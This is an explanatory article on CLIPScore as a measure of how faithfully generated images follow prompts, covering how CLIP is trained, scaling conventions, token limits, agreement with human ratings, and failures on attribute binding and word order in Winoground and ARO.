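# CLIPScore as a measure of prompt faithfulness, and where it fails

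## How CLIP scores an image against a prompt

CLIPScore measures how well an image and a piece of text match. It comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, the other turns the text into a list of the same length, and the score depends on how similar the two lists are. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *CLIPScore* for grading captions that software writes for photographs. Researchers now also use it to judge whether an AI-generated image shows what somebody asked for.

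### Why an automatic check is useful

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written request, called the prompt. The model is a neural network, a very large calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (the weights), which its makers tune on pictures and their captions. Many of these models start from random noise and remove it step by step, using the prompt to guide each step. Prompt faithfulness is whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, which is separate from whether it looks good. If the prompt was "a red cube", an attractive picture of a blue cube is unfaithful.

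Current models handle simple requests well and complicated ones much less well. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image, on prompts for scenes of plain coloured shapes that obeyed stated rules. Two annotators marked up the objects in all 3,887 images. The best model reached 98% on rules about a single object but 53% on conditional rules about several objects, such as a rule that only red objects may be to the right of another object. The best model succeeded 84% of the time when the prompt contained one rule and 20% when it contained several.

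People can find such errors, but it takes a lot of work. Google's *Imagen 3* (2024), a technical report on an image generator, describes an evaluation with 366,569 ratings from 3,225 raters. The raters found prompts of more than 100 words too cumbersome to check, so Google had them compare each generated image with a reference photograph instead. Hessel and colleagues, by contrast, could score roughly 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute with CLIPScore on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, 366,569 pairs would take about an hour and a half.

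Besides being fast, CLIPScore takes the prompt into account and needs fewer images than FID, a common measure that compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. *EMoE* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in image generators, gives CLIPScore priority over FID while acknowledging that CLIPScore has known biases. Hugging Face's *Evaluating Diffusion Models*, a guide for practitioners, now opens with a notice that it is outdated and points to the newer frameworks HEIM, T2I-CompBench and GenEval. But CLIPScore remains a standard point of comparison, and Abraham and colleagues still included it in October 2026.

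### How CLIP learns to match images with text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the web. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each one.

CLIP uses separate networks, called encoders, for the image and the text. In ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP used in the original CLIPScore, the image encoder takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, divides it into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and outputs 512 numbers. The usual procedure for larger pictures shrinks the shorter side to 224 pixels and keeps only the central square, which may crop out an object at the far edge of a wide image. The text encoder splits its input into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a vocabulary of about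 49,000, and also outputs 512 numbers.

Such a list of numbers is a vector, and the vector that stands for an image or a text is its embedding. CLIP is a dual encoder: the image encoder has no access to the text, the text encoder has none to the image, and the comparison uses only the two finished embeddings. The measure of comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

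$$\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{c})=\frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|\,\|\mathbf{c}\|}$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/(5×5) = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

At the start of training the encoders' outputs are meaningless. Training improves them through a matching exercise. The program takes a batch of N pairs, computes the cosine of every image with every caption, and checks how far each image's own caption stands out from the rest. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between image *i* and caption *j*. The quantity that training lowers, the contrastive loss, is

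$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image *i*, out of all captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption *i*. The temperature τ controls how sharply the probabilities react to differences between cosines. Take an invented batch of three pairs:

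| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bus" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog image | **0.30** | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| bus image | 0.17 | **0.28** | 0.16 |
| soup image | 0.14 | 0.17 | **0.29** |

This example uses τ = 0.07, the value with which Radford and colleagues began training. Dividing the dog image's three cosines by 0.07 gives 4.29, 2.57 and 2.14, whose exponentials are 72.7, 13.1 and 8.5. The right caption's share is 72.7 out of 94.3, or 0.77, and the negative logarithm of 0.77 is 0.26. The same calculation is done for the other two rows and the three columns, and the loss is the average of all six results, 0.28. The loss would be 1.10 if every caption had an equal share, and 0 if the right caption always had the whole share. The training program then adjusts the weights of both encoders slightly to reduce the loss, and moves on to the next batch. Radford and colleagues used batches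 of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions as well as the right one.

Training also adjusts τ, which cannot fall below 0.01. According to eval-learn's *CLIP Score*, the documentation of an evaluation toolkit, OpenAI's finished models multiply cosines by about 100, which is equivalent to τ = 0.01. At that setting, a caption whose cosine is 0.02 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. The loss depends only on differences between cosines, so adding 0.1 to every cosine in the table would not change it, and the formula sets no target cosine for a good match. Because the wrong captions in a batch mostly describe quite different pictures, the encoders can reach a low loss without capturing word order.

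### From the cosine to CLIPScore

CLIPScore takes the finished encoders as they are. With **v** for the image's embedding and **c** for the text's, Hessel and colleagues define it as

$$\text{CLIPScore}(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v})=2.5\times\max(\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}),\,0)$$

CLIPScore puts the words "A photo depicts" before each caption because this slightly improved agreement with human ratings. The score of a collection is the average score of its image-caption pairs.

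The factor of 2.5 makes the scores easier to read. A cosine can range from -1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative one, and nearly all the values they measured fell between about 0 and 0.4. Multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1, where most other caption metrics lie, without changing any rankings. A score above 1 remains possible. Hessel and colleagues also warned that the constant suits ViT-B/32 and that a larger model might have a different spread of cosines.

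Later authors have not kept to this definition. An image and prompt with a cosine of 0.30 score 0.75 on the original scale. *LLMScore* (2023) and *Rex* (2025) omit the factor of 2.5, so the same pair scores 0.30. *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (2024) and the widely available software documented on Lightning AI's *CLIP Score* page multiply the cosine by 100, so the pair scores 30. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) multiplies by CLIP's own learned scale, which is about 100 for OpenAI's models. All of these scores are called CLIPScore or CLIP score, and most of the papers cite Hessel and colleagues for the measure. Without a formula, a reader cannot tell whether a reported 0.30 is the plain cosine, which would be a fairly strong match, or a score on the original scale, which would mean a cosine of 0.12. An improvement of "one point" on the 100 scale is a change of 0.01 in the cosine.

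The 100 scale can also be misread as a percentage, but a score of 24 doesn't mean that an image is 24% right. Lightning AI describes the score as lying between 0 and 100, with higher values better, and in its worked example an image of random coloured pixels scores 24.4 against "a photo of a cat". That example uses ViT-B/16, a variant of the original model, so its scores are not exactly comparable with the original's.

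### Long prompts and the choice of CLIP model

OpenAI's CLIP models accept at most 77 tokens of text, including the start and end markers. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, put this at about three or four sentences. SigLIP, a similar model from Google, accepts at most 64 tokens. Software commonly cuts off any text beyond the limit. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, gave CLIP only the first 77 tokens of longer prompts. The detailed descriptions in DOCCI, a collection that Google used to test Imagen 3, average about 140 tokens. If such a prompt were cut this way, an image could omit everything in roughly the second half without lowering its score.

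The useful length seems to be shorter still. *Long-CLIP* (2024) measured how often CLIP ranked the right match first as captions grew longer, and found only slow improvement beyond 20 tokens. The position of text within the caption also matters. Lavoie and colleagues added copies of "This is a photo." to the start of two-sentence captions, and retrieval got worse for all four models tested, even though the lengthened captions still fit within the limit.

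Long-CLIP is a CLIP model with a longer text window, 248 tokens in the version that Lightning AI recommends. Abraham and colleagues chose it because their prompts were long. It reduces truncation more successfully than it reduces the bias towards the start of the text. When Lavoie and colleagues swapped the first and fourth sentences of long captions, its retrieval performance dropped by 9.7%. Deleting the first sentence, usually a summary, lowered it by 17.1%.

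Even for short prompts, the choice of CLIP model can change which image scores higher. *Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch* (2025), a paper on speeding up image generators, compares two images for the prompt "A group of zebras grazing in the grass." OpenAI's base and large models both gave the higher score to a picture with green land but no grass, while a CLIP model from the company Jina ranked the two as people did. This is a single example, chosen as representative, but Wiles and colleagues found differences on a larger scale. On one set of prompts, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 matched people's choice between two images 54.4% of the time, and PyramidCLIP, a variant with a similar design, did so 64.3% of the time. Lightning AI's software offers seven models, and its default, ViT-L/14, is not the one Hessel and colleagues used. A CLIPScore is hard to interpret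 without the name of its model, and scores from different models aren't directly comparable.

People choosing between two images also care about appearance, and *Human Preference Score* (2023) reports that the CLIP score is not sensitive to it. Preference models such as PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward address this. They start from CLIP or a similar network and are trained further on human choices between images. They predict which image people will like for a given prompt, so their scores mix faithfulness with appearance.

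### Three uses of one score

In caption choice, the image stays the same and the score is used to pick the right text. For a photo of a dog on a beach, "a dog on a beach" should score higher than "a dog in a car". In image ranking, the prompt stays the same and the images vary, as when four generated pictures of "a red cube on a blue sphere" are ranked by how faithful they are to the prompt. The last use compares models by their average score over many prompts. For example, the paper on faster generators reports 33.60 for the original Flux model and 33.76 for a version that needs a quarter of the steps. Those figures seem to be on the 100 scale, so the gap of 0.16 is 0.0016 in cosine.

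It is tempting to treat a success at one of these as evidence for the others. An invented case with two prompts and the right image for each shows why that fails:

| | "a dog in a red hat" | "a dog in a blue hat" |
|---|---|---|
| image with red hat | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| image with blue hat | 0.32 | 0.34 |

In each row, the correct caption scores higher, but in the first column the wrong image does. The second image has higher cosines with both texts, perhaps because its dog is larger and clearer. That advantage cancels out when comparing captions for the same image, but it biases comparisons between different images.

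Average scores can rank two generators wrongly even when the score ranks most pairs of images correctly. Suppose generator X is more faithful than generator Y on all three prompts in a test, and X scores 0.30, 0.30 and 0.24 while Y scores 0.29, 0.29 and 0.32. The scores rank the images correctly on two of the three prompts, but the average favours Y, 0.30 to 0.28, because of the large error on the third. Averaging over thousands of prompts shrinks random errors, though not errors that consistently favour one model's style, so a score that ranks single images poorly may still order models correctly.

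Researchers test these uses by measuring how well the score agrees with human judgements. Kendall's tau measures agreement by comparing two rankings pair by pair. If people rank four images A, B, C, D and the score ranks them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 - 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and -1 for reversed ones. Human ratings on a short scale contain many ties, which two versions of the measure, tau-b and tau-c, treat differently. Hessel and colleagues found that switching from one version to the other changed the tau for CIDEr, an older caption metric, from 35 to 38 on the same data (many papers multiply tau by 100).

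AUROC suits judgements that label each image either correct or incorrect. It is the chance that a random correct image scores above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the correct images score 0.31 and 0.27 and the incorrect ones score 0.29, 0.24 and 0.22, the correct image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. If the images come from different prompts, this is a harder test than image ranking, because scores must be comparable across prompts.

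CLIPScore became known for agreeing with human ratings of captions, which is evidence about how well it scores text for a given image. Wiles and colleagues tested CLIP on generated images, using four generators, about 2,000 prompts and more than 100,000 human annotations. They compared it with other metrics, including TIFA, which scores an image by asking a vision-language model questions about it. On prompts written to probe particular skills, TIFA was better at grading individual images. Its rank correlation with human ratings was between 0.32 and 0.39, depending on the rating method, compared with 0.18 to 0.26 for CLIP. CLIP was better at choosing between two images for the same prompt, and was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 53.2% for TIFA. TIFA was better at comparing generators overall. CLIP sometimes picked the worse generator as the better one, which TIFA never did, though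 some of the question-based scores missed real differences or found ones that weren't there.

Google found the same weakness with stronger generators. Its team doubted that metrics that had worked well in the past could still distinguish models of similar quality, so it checked three of them against its own human ratings before relying on any. CLIP ranked the models incorrectly in most cases. A score based on asking a large vision-language model whether the image matched the prompt agreed with the raters 80% of the time.

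## The original test against human ratings of captions

Before CLIPScore, most automatic metrics graded a caption by comparing it with references, captions that people had written for the same photograph. BLEU counts shared sequences of words. SPICE parses the sentences and compares the objects, attributes and relations they mention. These metrics can give a correct caption a low score because its words differ from the references, and references cost money to collect. CLIPScore needs only the image and the caption, so Hessel and colleagues tested whether its scores still agreed with human ratings.

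### Results on photo captions

The main test of CLIPScore used Flickr8K-Expert, a set of 5,664 photo-caption pairs. Three experts had rated each pair from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors). A second set, Composite, has about 12,000 ratings of captions for photographs from three collections. Pascal-50S contains 4,000 pairs of captions, and a metric is right when it gives the higher score to the caption that most annotators chose. FOIL tests whether a metric gives a caption a lower score when one noun is wrong.

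| Metric | Flickr8K-Expert (tau × 100) | Composite (tau × 100) | Pascal-50S, two correct human captions | FOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 30.8 | 30.6 | 60.4% | 82.6% |
| CIDEr | 43.9 | 37.7 | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 40.3 | 63.6% | 86.1% |
| CLIPScore | 51.2 | 53.8 | 56.5% | 87.2% |

The older metrics used four or five references per image in these tests, while CLIPScore used none. The metric closest to it on the first two sets was ViLBERTScore-F, which uses both the image and the references and scored 50.1 and 52.4.

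The exact values depend on easily overlooked choices about how to handle ratings and references. Hessel and colleagues treated every expert rating on Flickr8K as a separate data point, as most earlier papers had. Averaging the three ratings for each pair first would raise SPICE's tau from 44.9 to 52.9, a bigger change than CLIPScore's lead over it. In Composite, one of the rated captions for each image is also a reference, and keeping it among the references raises SPICE's tau from 40 to 53. The comparison in the table is fair because the same rules apply to all four metrics, but comparing a tau of 51.2 with a figure from a paper that used other rules means little.

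On Pascal-50S, CLIPScore was right 99.3% of the time when one of the two captions was wrong, 96.4% when a person had written one and a machine the other, and 70.4% when machines had written both. With two correct human captions it was right only 56.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This part of the test favours the older metrics, because the annotators judged the two candidates against a reference caption and never saw the photograph.

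Early versions of the paper gave 60.3% instead of 56.5%. In March 2022 Jin-Hwa Kim reported a discrepancy, and the team found that it had used a file with 11 judgments per pair instead of the intended 48. The correction also moved CLIPScore from ahead of BLEU-4, CIDEr and SPICE to behind all three on pairs of correct human captions.

The FOIL dataset pairs correct captions with copies in which one noun phrase is swapped for a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score for 87.2% of about 32,000 images. CIDEr reached 82.5% with one reference and 90.6% with four, so CLIPScore has the greatest advantage on this test when references are scarce. People get roughly 92% on a slightly different version of the task, judging one caption at a time.

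Some of these well-known photographs might have been in CLIP's training data, so Hessel and colleagues also tested CLIPScore on 250 personal photos that had never been posted online. Two captioning systems described each photo. CLIPScore picked the same caption as the majority of three of the researchers for 86% of the photos. Always choosing the shorter caption would have matched 72%, and agreement among the researchers was 93%. This result doesn't rule out memorisation on the public sets, but CLIPScore evidently works without it.

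### News, engaging captions and alt-text

Hessel and colleagues also tested CLIPScore on captions that do more than describe a photo. For *New York Times* pictures, annotators chose which of two machine captions was closer to the one the newspaper had printed. CLIPScore matched their choice 65% of the time, compared with 93% for METEOR, a reference-based metric. Many of the captions contained facts that no image could confirm. For a picture of a room, CLIPScore was higher for "The dining room at Elle Decor", while annotators preferred a caption naming the Junior League of New York, whose house tour had prompted the photograph. Hessel and colleagues advise against using CLIPScore without references for news.

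Another set paired plain descriptions with captions written in a given mood, such as "dramatic" or "sad". People found the moody caption more engaging in 65% of pairs, but CLIPScore was higher for the plain description in 80%. When both captions were moody, CLIPScore gave the higher score to the more engaging one 57% of the time, no better than choosing by length. This bias towards literal text is a flaw when measuring how engaging captions are, but it matters much less when measuring prompt faithfulness.

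The score did better on alt-text, the descriptions that Twitter users attach to images for blind readers. Its tau with ratings of usefulness was 48.4, compared with 15 for the best reference-based metric. These images had no proper references, though, so the reference-based metrics used the text of the tweet instead.

### What the tests left out

Pascal-50S and FOIL only test the choice between captions of the same image. The tau values on Flickr8K-Expert and Composite cover slightly more, because they also include comparisons between captions of different photographs. Hessel and colleagues also compared whole systems by their average scores, and found rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 with two human measures. But they had only 12 captioning systems, two of which had submitted identical captions, and they thought the sample too small for fine comparisons.

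The tests used mostly photographs, with some clip art, screenshots and memes, but no generated images. None of them used CLIPScore to rank several images made for the same prompt. The 2021 results therefore give no direct evidence of how well CLIPScore ranks generated images, which may contain errors that photographs never do, such as a cup that is half apple.

FOIL also doesn't test whether a score is sensitive to how the words in a caption are combined. CLIP can reject "bicycle" just by detecting that the photo shows a motorcycle. A score could therefore do well on FOIL and still fail to distinguish "a red cube and a blue sphere" from "a blue cube and a red sphere", which contain the same words.

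### Similar wording, different meaning

Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, argue that captions made by swapping or shuffling words are often unlike normal captions, so a model can easily reject them. To get more natural mistakes, they took questions about images that the model ALBEF had answered incorrectly. They then used a language model to turn each question into two caption-like sentences, one with the wrong answer and one with the right one. In their example, a photo shows a red car and a person in yellow pants. A model asked about the colour of the pants might answer "red", and the resulting false caption names a colour that is in the picture.

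CLIPScore failed to score the correct caption higher in 46.34% of 38,383 pairs, which is close to guessing. The majority vote of five human annotators was wrong in 15.4% of a sample of 2,000 pairs. A check of 100 supposedly incorrect answers found that 10 were correct, but label errors at that rate cannot explain the gap between CLIPScore and people.

PAC-S, a successor to CLIPScore, did no better, failing on 46.84% of the pairs. *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings* (2025) describes PAC-S as a response to CLIP's training on web alt-text, which differs from image captions.

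Further experiments by Ahmadi and Agrawal suggest what does affect the score. They rescaled each experiment's scores to run from 0 to 1, so the values below are not ordinary CLIPScores.

- **Naming more objects raises the score.** Sentences such as "There is a person" averaged 0.449 when they named one object in the image, 0.512 with two and 0.561 with three. With its words shuffled into nonsense, the three-object sentence still averaged 0.540, more than the two-object sentence in proper order.
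- **The sentence need not make sense.** For one photo, "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736, and the correct "The color of the grass is brown" scored 0.405. Over 23,841 images and questions, captions with an object from the image in place of the answer averaged 0.526, against 0.501 for the truth.
- **Order, negation and number have weak effects.** CLIPScore failed to put a correct caption above its shuffled version in 34.32% of cases, and ranked a negated version above the correct one in 41.36%. For "how many" questions, captions with wrong answers averaged slightly more than captions with right ones.

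These are all tests of choosing between captions. When the prompt is fixed, it names the same number of objects for every image, so a bias tied to that number cannot favour one image over another. However, the results suggest a related risk that an image with all the named objects could score well even if their colours, number or arrangement were wrong.

### From captions to generated images

People were applying CLIP to generated images before CLIPScore was published. In February 2021, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues presented the first DALL-E, OpenAI's text-to-image model, in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*. They usually generated 512 images for each caption and used CLIP to select the best match. They found that choosing from more images improved FID and the Inception Score, a measure of whether images show recognisable and varied objects, with diminishing returns beyond 32 images.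 But neither measure depends on the prompt, so the gains don't show that CLIP was choosing more faithful images.

Human voters comparing DALL-E with an older model, DF-GAN, chose the DALL-E image as the better match for the caption 93.3% of the time. This comparison can't separate the effect of the stronger generator from that of the selection step. Ramesh and colleagues also noticed mistakes in attribute binding. For "an illustration of a baby hedgehog in a christmas sweater walking a dog", the model sometimes put both animals in sweaters.

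By 2022 the score had become a standard measurement. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) introduced Google's first Imagen model in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. Their key automatic measures were FID, for image quality, and CLIP score, for how well the image matched the text. Generators like Imagen have a setting called the guidance weight, which controls how strongly the prompt steers each step of generation. Raising it improves the match but eventually makes pictures oversaturated and unnatural. The team ran each version of the model at many guidance weights and plotted CLIP score against FID, as *GLIDE* (2021) had done for an earlier generator. They counted a version as an improvement if it had a better FID at the same CLIP score.

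Saharia and colleagues wrote that CLIP is "ineffective at counting" and added human ratings partly for that reason. They trained versions of Imagen with two different text encoders, CLIP's own and a language model called T5-XXL. The two versions had similar CLIP scores and FID on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, but people preferred the T5-XXL version in all 11 categories of DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts. The similar scores may be due as much to the easier COCO captions as to an insensitive score, because the human raters judged images from different prompts.

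Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) made a more direct check in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*. They describe CLIPScore as a captioning metric "diverted" to image generation, and found that 17 of 37 text-to-image papers had relied on automatic measures alone. They used four models to generate images for 1,000 COCO captions, and asked three people to rate how well each image matched its caption, from 1 to 5. They had the real photographs rated the same way.

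| Source of images | Human rating of match | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 4.78 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion | 4.35 | 0.78 |
| LAFITE | 3.73 | 0.82 |
| CogView2 | 3.55 | 0.68 |
| GLIDE (small public version) | 2.96 | 0.68 |

CLIPScore separates the bottom two from the rest, but it reverses the order of the top three. LAFITE's training included a CLIP-based objective, which probably explains its high score, but Stable Diffusion had no such objective and still scored above the photographs. Otani and colleagues concluded that the score was already saturated and might no longer be useful for the best generators. The evidence is limited to average scores on ordinary captions and only five image sources, but most papers use CLIPScore for this kind of comparison.

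The practice continued anyway. *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (2025), for example, evaluates ways of setting the guidance weight by reporting both FID and CLIP score for 10,000 images.

### Attribute binding and negation in 2026

Some recent papers use CLIP on the prompts for which the early evidence is weakest. In *Golden RPG*, Li (2026) proposes a way to choose the starting noise of an image generator so that each part of the picture follows its own part of the prompt. One of the paper's measures, Attribute-Binding Accuracy, pairs each prompt with a hard negative made by swapping two attribute words, and counts how often the image has a higher CLIP cosine similarity with the original prompt than with the swapped one. Li recommends this as a free substitute for asking a vision-language model about the image.

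The test assumes that CLIP can tell the two prompts apart. If it cannot, a perfect image may fail and a wrong one may pass, and the accuracy reflects CLIP more than the generator. On prompts about spatial position, every method scored 0.5, the same as guessing. Li attributes this to the fact that such prompts rarely contain colour words to swap, which makes the test uninformative there. On texture and shape, all the methods scored within 0.06 of one another.

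Li also doubts the ordinary CLIP score. On all four types of prompt from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of compositional prompts, Golden RPG averaged 0.008 to 0.018 lower in cosine similarity than SDXL, the unmodified generator it builds on. Li argues that CLIP tends to give higher scores to images that are coherent as a whole, and that it is better to measure individual regions. Those regional measures are also CLIP similarities, computed on parts of the image. The evidence that doesn't depend on CLIP is a study in which 50 people chose the image that best matched the prompt, preferring Golden RPG to RPG, an earlier region-based method, in 67% of comparisons. The study did not include plain SDXL, so it doesn't show whether the lower CLIP scores were misleading.

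Kang and Lin (2026), in *NEGATE*, work on video generators and prompts with negations, such as "a person holding a phone but not using it". They compute CLIPScore between each frame and the full prompt, negation included, and average over the frames. They also point out that relying on CLIP alone could be circular, because its embeddings may represent negation poorly. They therefore add several other checks:

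- the CLIP similarity between the frames and the forbidden thing, which should be low;
- the confidence of an object detector that the forbidden thing is present;
- the verdict of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, on whether the video breaks the negation.

Overall, Kang and Lin's method came first on both CLIPScore and GPT-4o's judgments. GPT-4o found violations in 23% of the method's videos, compared with 36% for Mochi, the generator that the method modifies. The two measures agree less in individual categories. On prompts that exclude several things at once, such as "no students, no teacher, no books", HunyuanVideo had the highest CLIPScore of the four baselines (0.284) but also the most violations, in 96% of its videos. The baseline with the lowest CLIPScore (0.249) had violations in 78%. GPT-4o is not a fully independent judge, since it receives the forbidden concept from the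 same software that the method uses to find it. Kang and Lin acknowledge that their evaluation would not penalize mistakes by that software. They also asked 50 people to compare the videos for eight prompts, and 77.5% of the votes went to their method.

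## Attribute binding and word order: Winoground, ARO and later tests

The swap test in Golden RPG only works if CLIP can tell "a red cube and a blue sphere" from "a blue cube and a red sphere". Since 2022, researchers have tested this with captions that contain the same words and differ only in how the words combine. Most tests use photographs and measure whether CLIP picks the right caption. A few measure how it ranks images, and some compare its score with human ratings of generated images.

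### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 test items that four experts put together by hand. Each item has two images and two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order, and each fits one of the images better. In one item, the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants".

Call the captions $C_0$ and $C_1$ and the images that belong to them $I_0$ and $I_1$, and write $s(C,I)$ for the model's score. An item earns a text score of 1 if the model picks the right caption for both images:

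$$s(C_0,I_0)>s(C_1,I_0)\quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_0,I_1)$$

It earns an image score of 1 if the model picks the right image for both captions:

$$s(C_0,I_0)>s(C_0,I_1)\quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_1,I_0)$$

The group score is 1 only if all four inequalities hold. Here is the lightbulb item with invented cosines:

| | "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" |
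|---|---|---|
| plants around a bulb | **0.31** | 0.30 |
| bulb around plants | 0.27 | **0.28** |

In both rows, the right caption scores higher than the wrong one, 0.31 to 0.30 and 0.28 to 0.27, so the text score is 1. In the first column, the right image scores higher, but in the second, the wrong image scores 0.30 and the right one 0.28, so the image and group scores are both 0.

Random scores would satisfy each pair of inequalities a quarter of the time. For the group score, both correct pairings must score higher than both wrong ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders of four numbers, or one in six. The table gives the percentage of items solved by people, by chance and by ViT-B/32, the CLIP model used in the original CLIPScore.

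| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75 | 10.5 | 8.0 |

The human scores come from crowd workers who saw one image and one caption at a time and said whether the two matched. Thrush and colleagues expect people would do much better if they saw both images and both captions together.

CLIP picked both captions correctly for 123 of the 400 items, when guessing would average 100. Its text score was lower for captions with two main predicates (roughly, two statements), such as "left is blue and right is red", than for captions with one, at 19% compared with 35%. CLIP did best on a group of 26 items that includes "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", with a text score of 81%, above the human score of 77%. The word forms in that example differ between the captions, so a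 model can distinguish them without using word order.

### Choosing between two images

The image score is the closest part of Winoground to image ranking, and CLIP's 10.5% is well below chance. A little algebra shows how that can happen. Let *m* be the average score of the two right pairings minus the average score of the two wrong ones:

$$m=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[s(C_0,I_0)+s(C_1,I_1)-s(C_0,I_1)-s(C_1,I_0)\right]$$

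Let *a* be the difference between the two images' average scores over both captions, and *b* the difference between the two captions' average scores over both images. The image score is 1 exactly when *m* is larger than the absolute value of *a*, and the text score is 1 exactly when *m* is larger than the absolute value of *b*. In the lightbulb example, *m* is 0.01, *a* is 0.03 and *b* is 0. Captions with the same words tend to get similar average scores, but two different photographs may not, as in the earlier example of the dogs in hats.

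The image score is strict because the model must choose the right image for both captions in an item. CLIP did this in 42 of the 400 items. In the other 358, it was right for at most one caption, so its accuracy on individual captions was at most 55% (442 of 800), where guessing gives 50%.

None of the 12 models that Thrush and colleagues tested beat chance on the image score, and the best version reached 20.5%. CLIP's image score was 0 when both photographs came from the same series, usually with the same people and a similar background. This is discouraging for anyone using CLIPScore to choose among similar images generated from one prompt, although the test used photographs and the differences between them can be subtle.

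### ARO and shuffled captions

Winoground has only 400 items covering many kinds of difference, so its results for any one kind rest on few examples. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a test with more than 50,000 cases. A bag of words is a text treated as an unordered collection of its words.

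The attribute and relation items come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs labelled with objects, their attributes and the relations between them. A program finds two objects that each take up at least a quarter of the image's width and height, and crops the photograph to the smallest box containing both. It then fills in a template to make the true caption and swaps two words to make the false one. For a photograph of a crouched cat and an open door, the false caption in an attribute item describes an open cat and a crouched door. A relation item might pair "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". The program leaves out relations that are true in both directions, such as "next to".

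ARO's word-order items use ordinary captions from COCO and Flickr30k. The model has to pick the original from five versions, four of them scrambled in different ways. One method shuffles only the nouns and adjectives, which turns "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" into "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene". Another cuts the caption into groups of three words and shuffles the groups.

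| ARO test | Captions to choose from | Chance | CLIP (ViT-B/32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 2 | 50% | 62% |
| Relations | 2 | 50% | 59% |
| Order, COCO | 5 | 20% | 46% |
| Order, Flickr30k | 5 | 20% | 59% |

The 59% figure for relations is an average that weights each relation equally. "To the left of" and "to the right of" together make up 15,482 of the 23,937 relation cases, and CLIP scored 49% on each, so it got less than 59% of individual cases right.

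Yuksekgonul and colleagues also investigated why earlier tests had not revealed the problem. The usual test was retrieval, in which a model searches a whole dataset for the caption that matches an image, or the image that matches a caption. They repeated this test on the COCO test set, which has 5,000 images, after shuffling the words of every caption. CLIP still ranked a correct caption first for 34.1% of the images, down from 50.3% with the original captions. It ranked the correct image first for 20.5% of the shuffled captions, down from 30.1% of the originals.

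They describe the loss as marginal for most models, but CLIP loses about a third of its correct answers, which suggests that it makes some use of word order or is at least disturbed by odd sentences. It still gets the other two thirds right, far more than a random choice among thousands of captions would. Because CLIP can achieve most of its retrieval success with the words shuffled, good retrieval results are weak evidence that a model can bind attributes to objects.

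### Flaws in the tests

Some Winoground items are hard for reasons unrelated to word order. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 400 items and tagged those that posed other problems. In 38 items, an important detail is small, blurred or otherwise hard to see, and CLIP's group score on them was 0. They tagged 56 items for unusual images and 50 for awkward or unusual captions. Others require outside knowledge, such as the French words for hot and cold. Some captions fit both images about equally well, so even a person could not choose without seeing the alternative.

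Only 171 items received no tag, and CLIP scored low on these too. It beat chance on all three scores in only one group, 30 items that don't test composition because their swapped words belong to idioms or compounds such as "banana split". Diwan and colleagues also had CLIP search all 800 Winoground images for the one matching each caption. It ranked the right image first for 32.9% of captions and in the top two for only 54.4%, so confusion between the two images of an item can't be the whole problem. Winoground exaggerates how badly CLIP handles word order, but CLIP still does poorly when the questionable items are removed.

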